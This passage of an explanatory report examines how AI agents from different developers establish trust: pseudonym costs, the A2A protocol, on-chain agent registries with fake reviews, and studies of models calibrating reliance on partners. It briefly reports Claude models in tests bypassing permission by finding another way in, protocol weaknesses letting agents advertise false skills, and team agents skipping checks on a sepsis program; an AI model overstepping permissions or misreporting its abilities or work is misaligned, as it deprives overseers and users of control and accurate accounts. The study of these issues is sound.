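A film crew makes a similar inference when it trusts a stranger because she is the gaffer. But a gaffer had to earn that title, whereas a learned stereotype is only a correlation. Members of the trade scheme may be reliable because the scheme inspects them, or the buyer's agent may have met good ones by chance. If inspections stop, the agent may find out only when deliveries start to fail. Bad suppliers also have a reason to join once they know that membership wins orders.

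Stereotypes can also be unfair and prevent newcomers from disproving them. A reliable supplier outside the scheme starts with an estimate of 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so it gets no orders and cannot show that the estimate is wrong. Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan underestimated young civilian officials, but those officials could at least prove themselves because the soldiers had to keep working with them.

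A stereotype may cause the behaviour it predicts. Şensoy (2014) modelled biased players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that one player's bias can give others a reason to defect. A supplier has little to gain from being honest if it expects a buyer to treat it as a cheat however it behaves.

Agents can come to favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) describes a model in which agents learn how likely others are to cooperate and then act rationally, but develop this bias because they find it harder to tell outsiders apart than members of their own group. A buyer's agent might develop the same bias if it kept a separate record for each supplier agent made by its own developer but lumped all the others together.

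People also judge AI agents by irrelevant categories such as gender. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and given different gender labels. Participants exploited AI agents labelled female more than humans labelled female, and distrusted AI agents labelled male more than humans labelled male. An agent that learned whom to trust from records of human decisions could pick up the same biases.

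Giving outsiders an occasional small order would help by producing the missing evidence. FIRE's simulated buyers did something like this, sometimes choosing a supplier they knew nothing about, especially early on. The buyer bears the cost of these trials, but also gains if an outsider turns out to be cheaper or better than the members.

### When a new name is free

A newcomer may also be someone who has cheated before and returned under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes how a girl who said she was 15 deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies. Some parents stopped posting. Members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove that they were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

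Friedman and Resnick used a repeated game to ask how much of this suspicion is unavoidable. In each round, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. Suppose there are many players, and newcomers replace a tenth of them after every round, so the average player stays for ten rounds.

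If nobody can change names, players can punish a cheater by cheating them in the next round. Cheating gains 1 point now. The punishment takes away 2 points, and there is a 90% chance that the cheater will still be there to receive it. The expected loss is 1.8 points, so cheating leaves a player worse off.

If agents can change names freely, the cheat can escape the consequences by taking a new one. As long as the others cooperate with newcomers, the cheat gains a point every time and loses nothing.

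Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to pay dues. In Friedman and Resnick's version, established players cheat newcomers in some rounds, and the newcomers cooperate anyway. Let *q* be the probability that dues apply in a given round. A cheat who returns under a new name has a 90% chance of meeting an established player, and then loses 2 points if dues apply. Otherwise the cheat meets another newcomer, and misses the extra point that an established player could have taken. Allowing for the 10% chance of leaving first, the expected loss is

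0.9 × *q* × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71*q*.

This is more than the 1 point gained by cheating if *q* is above about 0.585, so dues need to apply in slightly more than half of all rounds.

Dues apply to honest newcomers too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. At that level of dues, honest newcomers can expect to earn roughly nothing in their first round, instead of 1 point. They recover some of this later by collecting dues from others. Over an average stay of ten rounds, they lose about 0.53 of a possible 10 points, or 5%. If a fifth of the players left after each round, the loss would be about 11%, so dues take a larger share of earnings in markets with many newcomers.

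Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group whose players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than making newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a record. Players could instead treat newcomers well and agree to stop cooperating for good as soon as anybody cheated, but then one malicious player or one mistyped key would end all cooperation.

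In their model, starting newcomers on small deals is also less efficient than dues, because small deals waste value, whereas dues pass some of it to established players. Small trial orders can still be useful in a real market because they can show whether a supplier is competent. The model doesn't include this benefit because all its players are equally able.

### Names that nobody can replace

An entry fee would also make it expensive to start again under a new name, but a fee high enough to stop a rich cheat may keep out poor, honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identity that a person can get only once in each market. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and refuses anyone who already has one. Players cheat anyone without such an identity, which gives honest people a reason to get one. Newcomers who have one no longer need to accept bad treatment before others trust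 them, and everyone cooperates except by mistake.

The applicant can still be anonymous. Friedman and Resnick compare the encryption to a sealed envelope containing a sheet of carbon paper and a letter that states the applicant's new name. The intermediary checks the applicant's signature on the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant can then prove that the name is valid without the intermediary learning it.

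This remedy works only if information about past behavior spreads. Friedman and Resnick assumed that everyone could see every past encounter. In a later model by Sugaya and Wolitzky, where a few players never cooperate, making identities visible does little to sustain cooperation in large groups, but letting partners talk when they meet helps much more.

A permanent name is not enough to establish an AI agent's identity. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that well-known reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't deal with agents whose code has been replaced. They propose tying an agent's identity to both its code and the user responsible for it. The link to the user matters most when new names are easy to get, because a permanent name for each copy of an agent would achieve little if the owner could start another copy.

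### Choosing between three suppliers

The table shows what the buyer's agent might estimate for Ash, Birch and Cedar, first if it accepts the evidence and then if something is wrong with the evidence. The estimates for Ash and Birch start from a Beta(1, 1) prior.

| Supplier | Evidence | Estimate | Possible problem | Estimate with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Witnesses report 18 good deliveries and 2 bad ones | 0.86 | Ten of the good reports come from agents working with Ash | 0.75 |
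| Birch | Five good signed references | 0.86 | Birch picked them from 20 jobs | 0.61 |
| Cedar | Belongs to a scheme whose members succeed 90% of the time | 0.90 | The scheme stopped inspecting, and new members succeed 60% of the time | 0.60 |

All three suppliers are above the threshold of 0.8 if the evidence is sound and below it if not. Cedar, the only one with no record, looks best if the evidence is sound. But it could be a supplier that other buyers have already rejected under another name, which neither witnesses nor references would reveal.

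The buyer's agent can find out who owns the agents that praised Ash, ask Birch about its last five jobs, and check whether the figures for the scheme are recent. Averaging the results of all three methods for a single supplier would not replace these checks, because a dishonest supplier could recruit false witnesses, choose its references and also join the scheme.

An agent can also change the terms of the deal. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011), in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat incentives, monitoring and reputation as controls that let an agent delegate work even when trust is low. If the supplier agrees to be paid after delivery, a failure might cost the buyer only £50 in lost time. The threshold then falls from 0.8 to 50/150, or about 0.33, and all three suppliers are worth using even on the lower estimates.

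Payment after delivery is also a form of dues. Friedman and Resnick describe a similar custom among people who traded playing cards online: the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. An honest Cedar would lose little by waiting for its money, while a cheat that planned to disappear with the payment would get nothing. But Cedar then has to trust the buyer to pay, which is reasonable only if the buyer has a reputation to lose. If the buyer is new too, the two need a third party to hold the money until the parts arrive.

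## What can agents from different developers verify about each other?

Before the buyer's agent can order anything from Cedar, it has to find Cedar's agent, learn what it offers and exchange messages with it. Agents from different developers can do this through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a set of common rules that Google launched in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation, which published Ghumare's guide, took over A2A in August 2026.

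### One first contact

An agent that accepts work through A2A has an agent card, a file that describes it to other agents. Cedar's card is at a standard location on its website, so the buyer's agent can fetch the card if it knows the web domain. The buyer's agent could also get the card from a catalogue, but A2A has no standard catalogue, so somebody has to build or buy one.

The card lists Cedar's name, provider, version and skills, the addresses where it takes requests, and the credentials callers need. The buyer's agent picks the first address that uses a message format it supports. It then proves its identity, for example with a secret key or a digital certificate, and sends its order for machine parts.

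Cedar can answer at once or open a task, a unit of work with its own ID that the buyer's agent can follow. A task may pause if Cedar needs more information or permission, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the task is completed, Cedar returns its output, called an artifact, which in this case is a dispatch note.

The buyer's agent never sees Cedar's model, tools, memory or plans. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this guiding principle "opaque execution". Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) explain in *A2ABREAK* that this design lets companies work together without exposing their intellectual property, but leaves a client unable to verify what the other agent does with a task.

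How much this matters depends on the artifact. If Cedar had written a computer program, the buyer's agent could test it regardless of how Cedar wrote it. A dispatch note, however, describes an event in a warehouse, and the status "completed" means only that Cedar's agent marked the task as complete.

### What an agent card proves

A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes the card as an agent's "self-description" and compares it to a business card. Google Cloud's documentation defines skills as actions that the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", but the protocol doesn't require anyone to test whether the agent can perform them. As Lotfi and colleagues point out, an agent can therefore follow the protocol fully and still advertise abilities it lacks. Ghumare likens the sample requests on a card to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

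Cedar can sign its card digitally, although A2A makes this optional. If the buyer's agent knows which key belongs to Cedar, a valid signature guards against a forged card that directs orders elsewhere. But as with Birch's signed references, the signature doesn't prove that the card's contents are true. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare stresses that a client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

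Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses that remain when everyone obeys the rules and uses every optional protection, including signing. With the help of AI, they converted the specification into 929 precise statements and then into a model with 37 possible states for an exchange. They identified eleven weaknesses, one of which is that nobody verifies agents' skills. Expert review supported about 73% of the problems their method flagged. Because they analysed the written rules, their results don't show how often anyone exploits these weaknesses. The protocol's maintainers are working with them on the two most serious.

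### Four kinds of proof

An agent deciding whether to rely on a stranger may want proof of the stranger's identity, authority to act for someone, ability and past conduct. A2A helps mainly with identity and authority.

| Proof | What the buyer's agent wants to know | What A2A supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this really Cedar's agent? | A web domain, secure connections and an optional signature |
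| Authority | May this agent make commitments for Cedar, or for anyone else it claims to represent? | Access checks between neighbouring agents, and a way to request permission during a task |
| Ability | Can Cedar supply the right parts on time? | Cedar's own list of skills |
| Conduct | Has Cedar dealt honestly with others? | Nothing |

Authority gets harder to prove when agents pass work on. Suppose Cedar gives the delivery to a haulier's agent, which books a driver through a third agent. Each agent identifies itself only to the next one, so the third agent can tell that the haulier's agent is calling but can't verify who originally ordered the delivery.

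A2A is more helpful when an agent discovers it needs permission. The haulier's agent can pause the task and explain what it needs, and Cedar's agent can grant the request, refuse it or pass it up to the buyer. Pausing doesn't authorise anything, and an agent must not assume a credential it received during one pause also covers later requests. But the protocol can't make an agent ask for permission if it has found another way in, as Claude models sometimes did in Anthropic's tests.

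*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. An agent card can name the operator and the version, but the evidence of past behaviour has to come from another source. The version number is informative only if the operator changes it whenever the agent's behaviour might change.

### A public record of agents

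*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries to supply what A2A lacks. The registries run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single company controls. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. In the reputation registry, clients leave a score and tags for what it measures, such as uptime. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might put down a deposit and repeat the job, or special hardware might certify which program ran.

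De Rossi and colleagues wanted higher-stakes tasks to require stronger proof, so that a medical diagnosis would need more than a pizza order. Even the strongest technical check has limits. According to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a trusted computer can prove that a particular program produced an output from a given input. It can also prove that the program took its data from a particular website, but not that the website's information was correct. The buyer's agent could therefore get proof that Cedar's agent read the word "dispatched" in a warehouse database, but not that the parts were on the lorry.

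An owner can also transfer an agent's number to someone else. The feedback stays attached to the number, so the new owner could take over a good record without having earned it.

### What the registries contained

The first of these registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and piece of feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records but no working validation registry, so the strongest form of proof in the design was not yet available.

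| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents with feedback left after removal of suspect reviews | 1,312 | 954 | 3,770 |
| Share of feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

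Only about 7% of the registered agents had a valid description and declared a service that others could use. More than half of those on Ethereum had never linked to a description. Many descriptions were copies, and the 50 most common texts covered 77% of the agents with a usable description. Some of this is harmless, because people may reserve a number before their agent is ready, and some platforms register agents in bulk and hand them out to users. But agents that didn't get a description within a day or so of registration rarely got one later.

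About a fifth of all registered agents had feedback. After Xiong and colleagues removed reviews from suspect accounts, only 6,036 agents, or 3.5%, had any left. Even fewer probably had meaningful feedback, because only around 900 of the 155,000 records pointed to a payment or a task, and the registry doesn't check whether such evidence is genuine.

The researchers treated reviewers as suspect if their accounts' first funds came from the same source, directly or through other accounts. This flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Shared funding doesn't prove collusion, since two strangers may get their first coins from the same place. However, the largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and tags, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers left 29,444 records. The method may miss people who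 fund each of their accounts separately.

Among agents that also had other feedback, the suspect reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some accounts may be promoting their own agents and others attacking competitors, or a program may be posting the same scores everywhere. Either way, the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent works.

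Missing evidence of payment is weaker grounds for suspicion. On Base, only 6% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the kind the researchers looked for, but the others could have used a free service or paid in another way. The buyer's agent still can't tell such clients from accounts that never used the service.

Honest scores would be hard to combine too, because reviewers don't share a scale. On Ethereum, scores with the tag "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were apparently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. If one client gives Cedar 5 out of 5 and another gives it 90 out of 100, the plain average is 47.5, which looks like a poor score even though both clients were satisfied. On Base, most of the scores above 100 were revenue figures rather than ratings.

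Scores are also cheap to change. The registry's own summary is a plain average, so one extreme record can outweigh hundreds of honest ones. Even with ratings capped at 100, one more top rating would have lifted the median agent's score above 90. Leaving a record typically costs about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70. Payments this small limit the damage so far, but they also give few honest clients much reason to write careful reviews.

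Xiong and colleagues conclude that the reputation registry can't yet serve as a trust signal, and their evidence strongly supports this. The standard's designers tell users to choose which reviewers to count instead of relying on the plain average, and they expect separate services to work out who is credible. But Xiong and colleagues say no such layer of reviewer reputation exists yet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* reports that Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations but little real operation. Their study covers Ethereum, so it partly re-examines the same records.

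The 2025 draft had a stricter feedback rule that tied reviews to accepted tasks. An agent that accepted a task would authorise that client to review the agent afterwards. The current version lets anyone except the agent's own owner or operators leave a review. Even under the older rule, a dishonest agent could have accepted tasks only from friendly clients, much as Birch picked its best references.

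Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a payment or task and defining a scale for each tag. They also recommend using a median, which nobody can fully control without about half the records, and treating accounts with the same source of funds as one reviewer. These repairs are sensible, but the researchers haven't tested them, and a payment is weak evidence if the supplier also controls the customer.

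### Open registries or trusted certifiers?

The case for an open registry is that no company can keep Cedar out. Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper (2025), in *Towards Multi-Agent Economies*, propose publishing agent cards on a blockchain, where anyone can add an entry, everyone can read it and only its owner can change it. They contrast this with a proposed agent name service, which relies on central authorities to issue certificates. They argue that the name service makes identities verifiable but gives up decentralisation.

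Open identity systems are good at showing that the same party has returned. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares A2A with the Agent Network Protocol, which uses identifiers that don't depend on a central authority. However, such an identifier can't show whether its holder is also using others, and where new identifiers are free, a cheat can easily return under a new one.

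A trusted certifier can check the company behind an agent and refuse to give it a second identity. It can also test an agent before it has any customers, which would help Cedar more than any review system could. But the certifier may make mistakes, charge more than a small supplier can pay, or shut out a competitor. Its test results also go out of date when the agent changes. A standard that requires everyone to use one registry could also concentrate control. In a public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant objected that a single registry would force all agents to use the same way to find and identify each other.

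A common worry is that reputation favours incumbents, and it does so much less when agents estimate reliability than when they count sales. Vaziry and colleagues suggest that an agent becomes more trustworthy the more often others pay for its services. Suppose an established supplier has made 900 good deliveries and 100 bad ones. If agents ranked suppliers by number of payments, Cedar would need more than 1,000 sales to overtake it, however good its work. The Beta method, starting from no information, estimates the established supplier's reliability at 0.899. Cedar would reach 0.900 after eight good deliveries in a row, although on far less evidence. It would still have to persuade someone to place those eight orders.

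Making reviews harder to fake can further disadvantage new agents. Xiong and colleagues suggest giving more weight to scores from many distinct reviewers who can prove a transaction, and possibly to reviewers who have paid more. Both changes would help agents that already have many customers. The researchers say future work should examine how such designs affect new agents.

Certifiers can favour incumbents too, if they charge high fees or ask for a long record. An open registry could limit this by letting several certifiers add signed statements and letting each client choose which ones to believe. A draft standard on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site would add five types of verification to ERC-8004, along with a single risk score from 0 to 100. The separate results would be more useful to the buyer's agent than the combined score, since an agent with excellent security can still deliver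 the wrong parts.

For now, the buyer's agent has better reason to rely on a certifier it already knows than on the average score in an open registry. But Xiong and colleagues studied only open registries, so their results don't show how well certifiers would judge agents. It is also unclear whether open registries need a blockchain. Allen and colleagues say blockchain's supporters haven't yet shown convincingly what it adds to payments between agents compared with centralised systems. A public database run by a trade body could hold the same feedback, and would face the same problem of fake reviewers.

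### Stating what nobody has checked

Cards and registries describe an agent in general, but the buyer's agent also needs to know about the particular work it has received. Pranav V and colleagues propose that agents attach a short record to everything they hand over. The record identifies the artifact, the agent that produced it, and the configuration, meaning how others will rely on the work (for example, a person may review it, or other agents may build on it directly). It also lists the producing agent's claims about the work, its evidence for them, and anything it could not verify.

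In one example, an agent passes a software design to another agent that will write the code. The first agent reports that it checked the design against the existing project's structure, but warns that it didn't check the version of one component. The programming agent can then check that component before it starts. Without the warning, it would have to check everything or trust the whole design without checking.

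Such warnings matter more as work passes through more hands. Suppose four agents in a row each make one unchecked assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the risks are independent, there is an 18.5% chance that at least one assumption is wrong, yet the last agent may know only about its own. People can lose track of assumptions too. Pranav V and colleagues describe a developer who approves a design once and never rereads it, but keeps relying on it through the code another agent builds from it.

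Like an agent card, a handoff record is the agent's own statement. A dishonest agent can leave the list of unverified items empty, and a careless one may not realise what it missed. But a specific claim is easier to test than a general one. If Cedar says it checked the part numbers against the order and the buyer's agent finds a mismatch, the buyer's agent has learned something about Cedar's integrity or competence. One wrong part would prove much less if Cedar had only described itself as reliable.

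The proposal is untested. Pranav V and colleagues leave open who should validate the records and how to combine them along a chain of more than two agents. A record that grows with every handoff could become too long to be useful. It is also unclear whether agents would act on the warnings.

### Compared with a film crew

A2A gives agents a common format for describing their skills on an agent card, with a name, tags and examples for each skill, but Ghumare notes that the protocol doesn't define what any of these mean. "Delivery" might include unloading for one supplier and stop at the warehouse gate for another, so the buyer's agent has to work out the meaning from the wording, or ask. On a film set, by contrast, everyone knows roughly what a newly hired gaffer will do.

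The registries are meant to do some of what a hiring network does. A production manager who asks about a grip usually knows who is answering, and a colleague who recommends a bad one risks their own standing. But most reviewers in the registries risk nothing, and a client can't easily find out who they are. An agent's reputation also doesn't seem to carry over well from one registry to another. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents that had registered on several blockchains and found no significant correlation. However, the scores are so unreliable that even a real similarity would be hard to detect.

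Agents also have a harder time correcting problems on the spot. The sound mixer on the horror film could see that the marker was missing and ask for it before the next take. Under A2A, Cedar can send partial results as it works or pause to ask a question, but the buyer's agent sees only what Cedar sends. Once Cedar marks a task as completed, the buyer's agent has to open a new task to send any more messages about it. The buyer's agent could therefore split a large order into several small ones and check each delivery before placing the next. This would also let Cedar correct a misunderstanding before it affects the whole order.

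## Do AI agents rely on each other by the right amount?

A buyer's agent that splits a large order into small ones still has to decide how closely to check each delivery. Checking too much wastes money, and checking too little means paying for the wrong parts. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested how well seven AI models make such decisions.

They wrote 324 scenarios about working with an imperfect partner, with three decisions in each. The instructions give the partner's chance of success, the cost of each option and what the model will find out from choosing it. A program can therefore work through every sequence of choices and outcomes to find the choice with the lowest expected cost at each stage.

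In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another X. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. The partner succeeds 90% of the time on types it is good at and 30% of the time on the others. The model can hand over each job for free or pay for a backup, which guarantees the result but reveals nothing about the partner. On the last job, a failure costs 12 and a backup costs 3.5.

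If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of redrawing its ability at X by coin toss, which lowers the figure to 72.5%. The partner will succeed at the last job 73.5% of the time, so giving it that job loses 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, slightly less than the backup costs. If the partner fails at the first job, the expected loss would be 5.88, so the backup would be better. The result of the Y job should not affect the choice, because the two abilities are independent.

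| Model | Best choice at all three stages | Unneeded tests bought, out of 32 | Best first choice when ordinary work is informative, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

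A model can rely on a partner by almost exactly the right amount when it knows the odds, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The lower scores don't measure reliance alone, because an unreadable reply ended a scenario and counted as a mistake. At least 41 of DeepSeek's 72 failed scenarios must have included such a reply, given the number of decisions it never reached. Qwen's score has the same problem. Most mistakes also had small consequences. Averaged over all their decisions, the models lost between 0.2% and 8% of the difference between the best option and the worst.

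Some models changed their reliance in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Chu and Huang tested models on 36 pairs of cases that differed only in the partner's record or the rules behind it. Sonnet 5 changed its choice in every pair where it should have and in no others, but both of its choices were optimal in only 31 pairs. In one pair, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract after good work and to use a contract that rewarded performance after bad work. Sonnet 5 and Gemini instead chose the performance contract after good work and paid for a guarantee after bad work.

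Better estimates of the partner's reliability might not fix this. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities, updated after each result. Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its mistakes but made five new ones.

### Tests and ordinary work

In 74 of the scenarios, the models could test one of two partners before work began, and they knew which one might later be replaced. In 32 of these scenarios, a test cost more than it would save, but six of the seven models still bought tests, 108 in total. All but one were tests of the partner who would stay. The models may have understood which result would remain useful, but not whether it was worth the price.

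In one example, an archive team can test a junior source for 0.30. The result would help with later decisions, but would save only 0.046 on average, so buying the test raises the expected cost of the whole job from 10.009 to 10.262. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

Of the 108 unneeded tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision. Similarly, a gaffer who will use a grip whatever a former colleague says gains nothing by phoning that colleague, even if the call changes the gaffer's opinion of the grip. Some models also tested too little. Haiku 4.5 skipped the test in 8 of the 42 scenarios where one was worth buying.

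Ordinary work can also show how reliable a partner is. In one scenario, two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one particular adviser. But reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked, while relying on one adviser reveals whether that adviser was right, which helps with the next two decisions. Starting with one adviser therefore lowers the expected cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681, despite the slightly higher immediate cost.

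There were 15 scenarios like this, in which the cheapest first step was not the best one. Sonnet 5 took the cheapest step in 14 of them and Haiku 4.5 in all 15. Chu and Huang then compared seven of these scenarios with versions in which the model could learn about its partner only by paying for an audit. Sonnet 5 bought the right audit in all seven audit versions but never chose the more informative way of working in the originals. Qwen also bought the right audit in all seven, and chose the more informative way of working in one of the originals.

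The likely reason is that an audit is clearly labelled as a source of information, so a model that follows a simple rule such as "check when unsure" will buy it. The single reservation in the route scenario has no such label, so the model has to work out how each outcome would change its later decisions to see the reservation's value. Sonnet 5 also bought unneeded tests in 29 of 32 scenarios, so its perfect record with audits may reflect a habit of buying tests more than good judgement about when to buy them. An agent with this habit would do badly at learning how good a colleague is by working with them, which film crews rely on.

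### How agents respond to a teammate's record

Chu and Huang gave their models the odds, but agents usually have to infer them. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had models learn a teammate's reliability over a series of games. In each game, four agents try to escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each agent can see one puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. In every round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to see and solve a teammate's puzzle, or enter a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the agent that entered it. If nobody enters a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

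Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a script that Chen could set to be right or wrong. Chen measured trust by how much less the copies checked than the same model did with no memory of earlier games. This comparison matters because some models check a lot whatever their teammates do.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a teammate who was always right | With a teammate who was wrong once, in the first game |
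|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when the scripted teammate was always right, while the two smaller models changed much less. But the table counts checks on every teammate, including copies of the same model. Without memory, only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks were on the scripted teammate, so nearly all of its 85% reduction came from checking its own copies less. Opus 4.6 did check the scripted teammate less, going from roughly 1.2 checks per game to 0.2. The measure therefore reflects trust in the whole team at least as much as trust in the scripted teammate.

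Chen found that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Within a few games, models checked a teammate with a clean record less, but if the teammate made one early mistake, most models still hadn't returned to that low level of checking by the end of eleven games. Sonnet 4.6 was an exception on this measure, checking just as little after an early mistake as with a perfect teammate.

Slow recovery of trust may be partly justified. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, a teammate with eleven successes has an estimated reliability of 0.92, while one with ten successes and one failure has 0.85. Someone who counts the evidence correctly should therefore trust the second teammate slightly less.

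The effect of when mistakes happened is harder to justify. Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at the teammate when the teammate's mistakes came in games one and two, but 24% when they came in games one and five. From the sixth game on, both teammates have two failures and the same number of successes, so their trust scores would be equal under the Beta method. A method that gave old evidence less weight would produce a lower score for the teammate with the later mistake. Chen suggests that two failures in a row form a story about an unreliable partner. The agents also had to infer mistakes from conflicting answers and failed passwords, so two in a row may have been easier to notice.

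Constant checking hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash in games with an imperfect teammate. Its copies survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody entered a password. But delay in the game kills someone, whereas a buyer's agent can often hold back a payment for an hour with little harm. Chen also didn't calculate the ideal number of checks, and ran only five series per model with the perfect teammate. Agents adjusted their trust in these games, but the results don't establish whether they adjusted it by the right amount.

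### Track records and first impressions

An agent may also ignore a teammate's record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave small models answers from two peers, one who had been right in the last five rounds and one who had always been wrong. After training the models to give correct final answers, they secretly swapped the peers, so that the reliable one was now wrong.

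When a formerly reliable peer gave wrong answers and the peers explained their reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. A model that relied on the peers' records should have repeated that peer's mistakes, but Qwen evaluated the new answers and made little use of who gave them. This worked well as long as one answer was right. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%.

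Zhou and colleagues got models to use the record by splitting the task in two. The model first sees only the record and writes down how reliable each peer is. It then sees its notes, the new question and the peers' answers. On coding problems where the peers gave no reasons, this raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 50.0% to 75.7% without any training.

Larger models also improved. When three of four peers gave deliberately wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash went from 84.4% to 97.8%. However, the larger models were compared with a condition that had no record, so this result shows that the record is useful but doesn't show whether a model has to judge it separately.

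Relying on the record can also make an agent less accurate. When the researchers swapped the peers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. A buyer's agent that judged suppliers by their records would cope better with a persuasive but unreliable supplier, but worse with a good one whose developer had just replaced its model.

When an agent has no record of its partner, it has to start from a general expectation. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured this expectation in 20 models. It used the kind of trust game that people played with a chatbot, in which the second player decides how much of a tripled sum to return. The researchers showed a model five past games and asked what share of the money the second player would return next time. They used its answer to generate five new games, showed it those, and repeated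 this 30 times. The influence of the original games fades, and the model's answers settle around its default expectation.

People return about 37% on average. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to human behaviour, while Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns. Two agents powered by different models could therefore start with different levels of trust in the same stranger, even if they have the same information. However, the prompt was about players in an economics experiment, so the models might make different predictions about a supplier's agent.

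Yan and colleagues also varied the description of the player who *sends* the money. GPT-4.1 predicted that this player would get back about 20% if competent but cold, 35% if warm but not competent, and 45% if both. This suggests that the model predicts people will treat a warm partner better, but it doesn't show that the model would rely on one itself. If models weighed warmth this heavily when choosing a partner, a supplier could gain trust simply by writing a friendlier agent card.

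### Who checks the whole job?

In a group, each agent may leave a check to another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

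The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's programs, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 with Opus 4.7. The single agent's choice shows what the same model did when nobody else could take responsibility, but it was not the correct answer, since catching more cases cost more money.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help.

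They tried several remedies on the sepsis program and on a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. The table gives each arrangement's gain in safety over the ordinary team in percentage points, averaged across five Claude models. Asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
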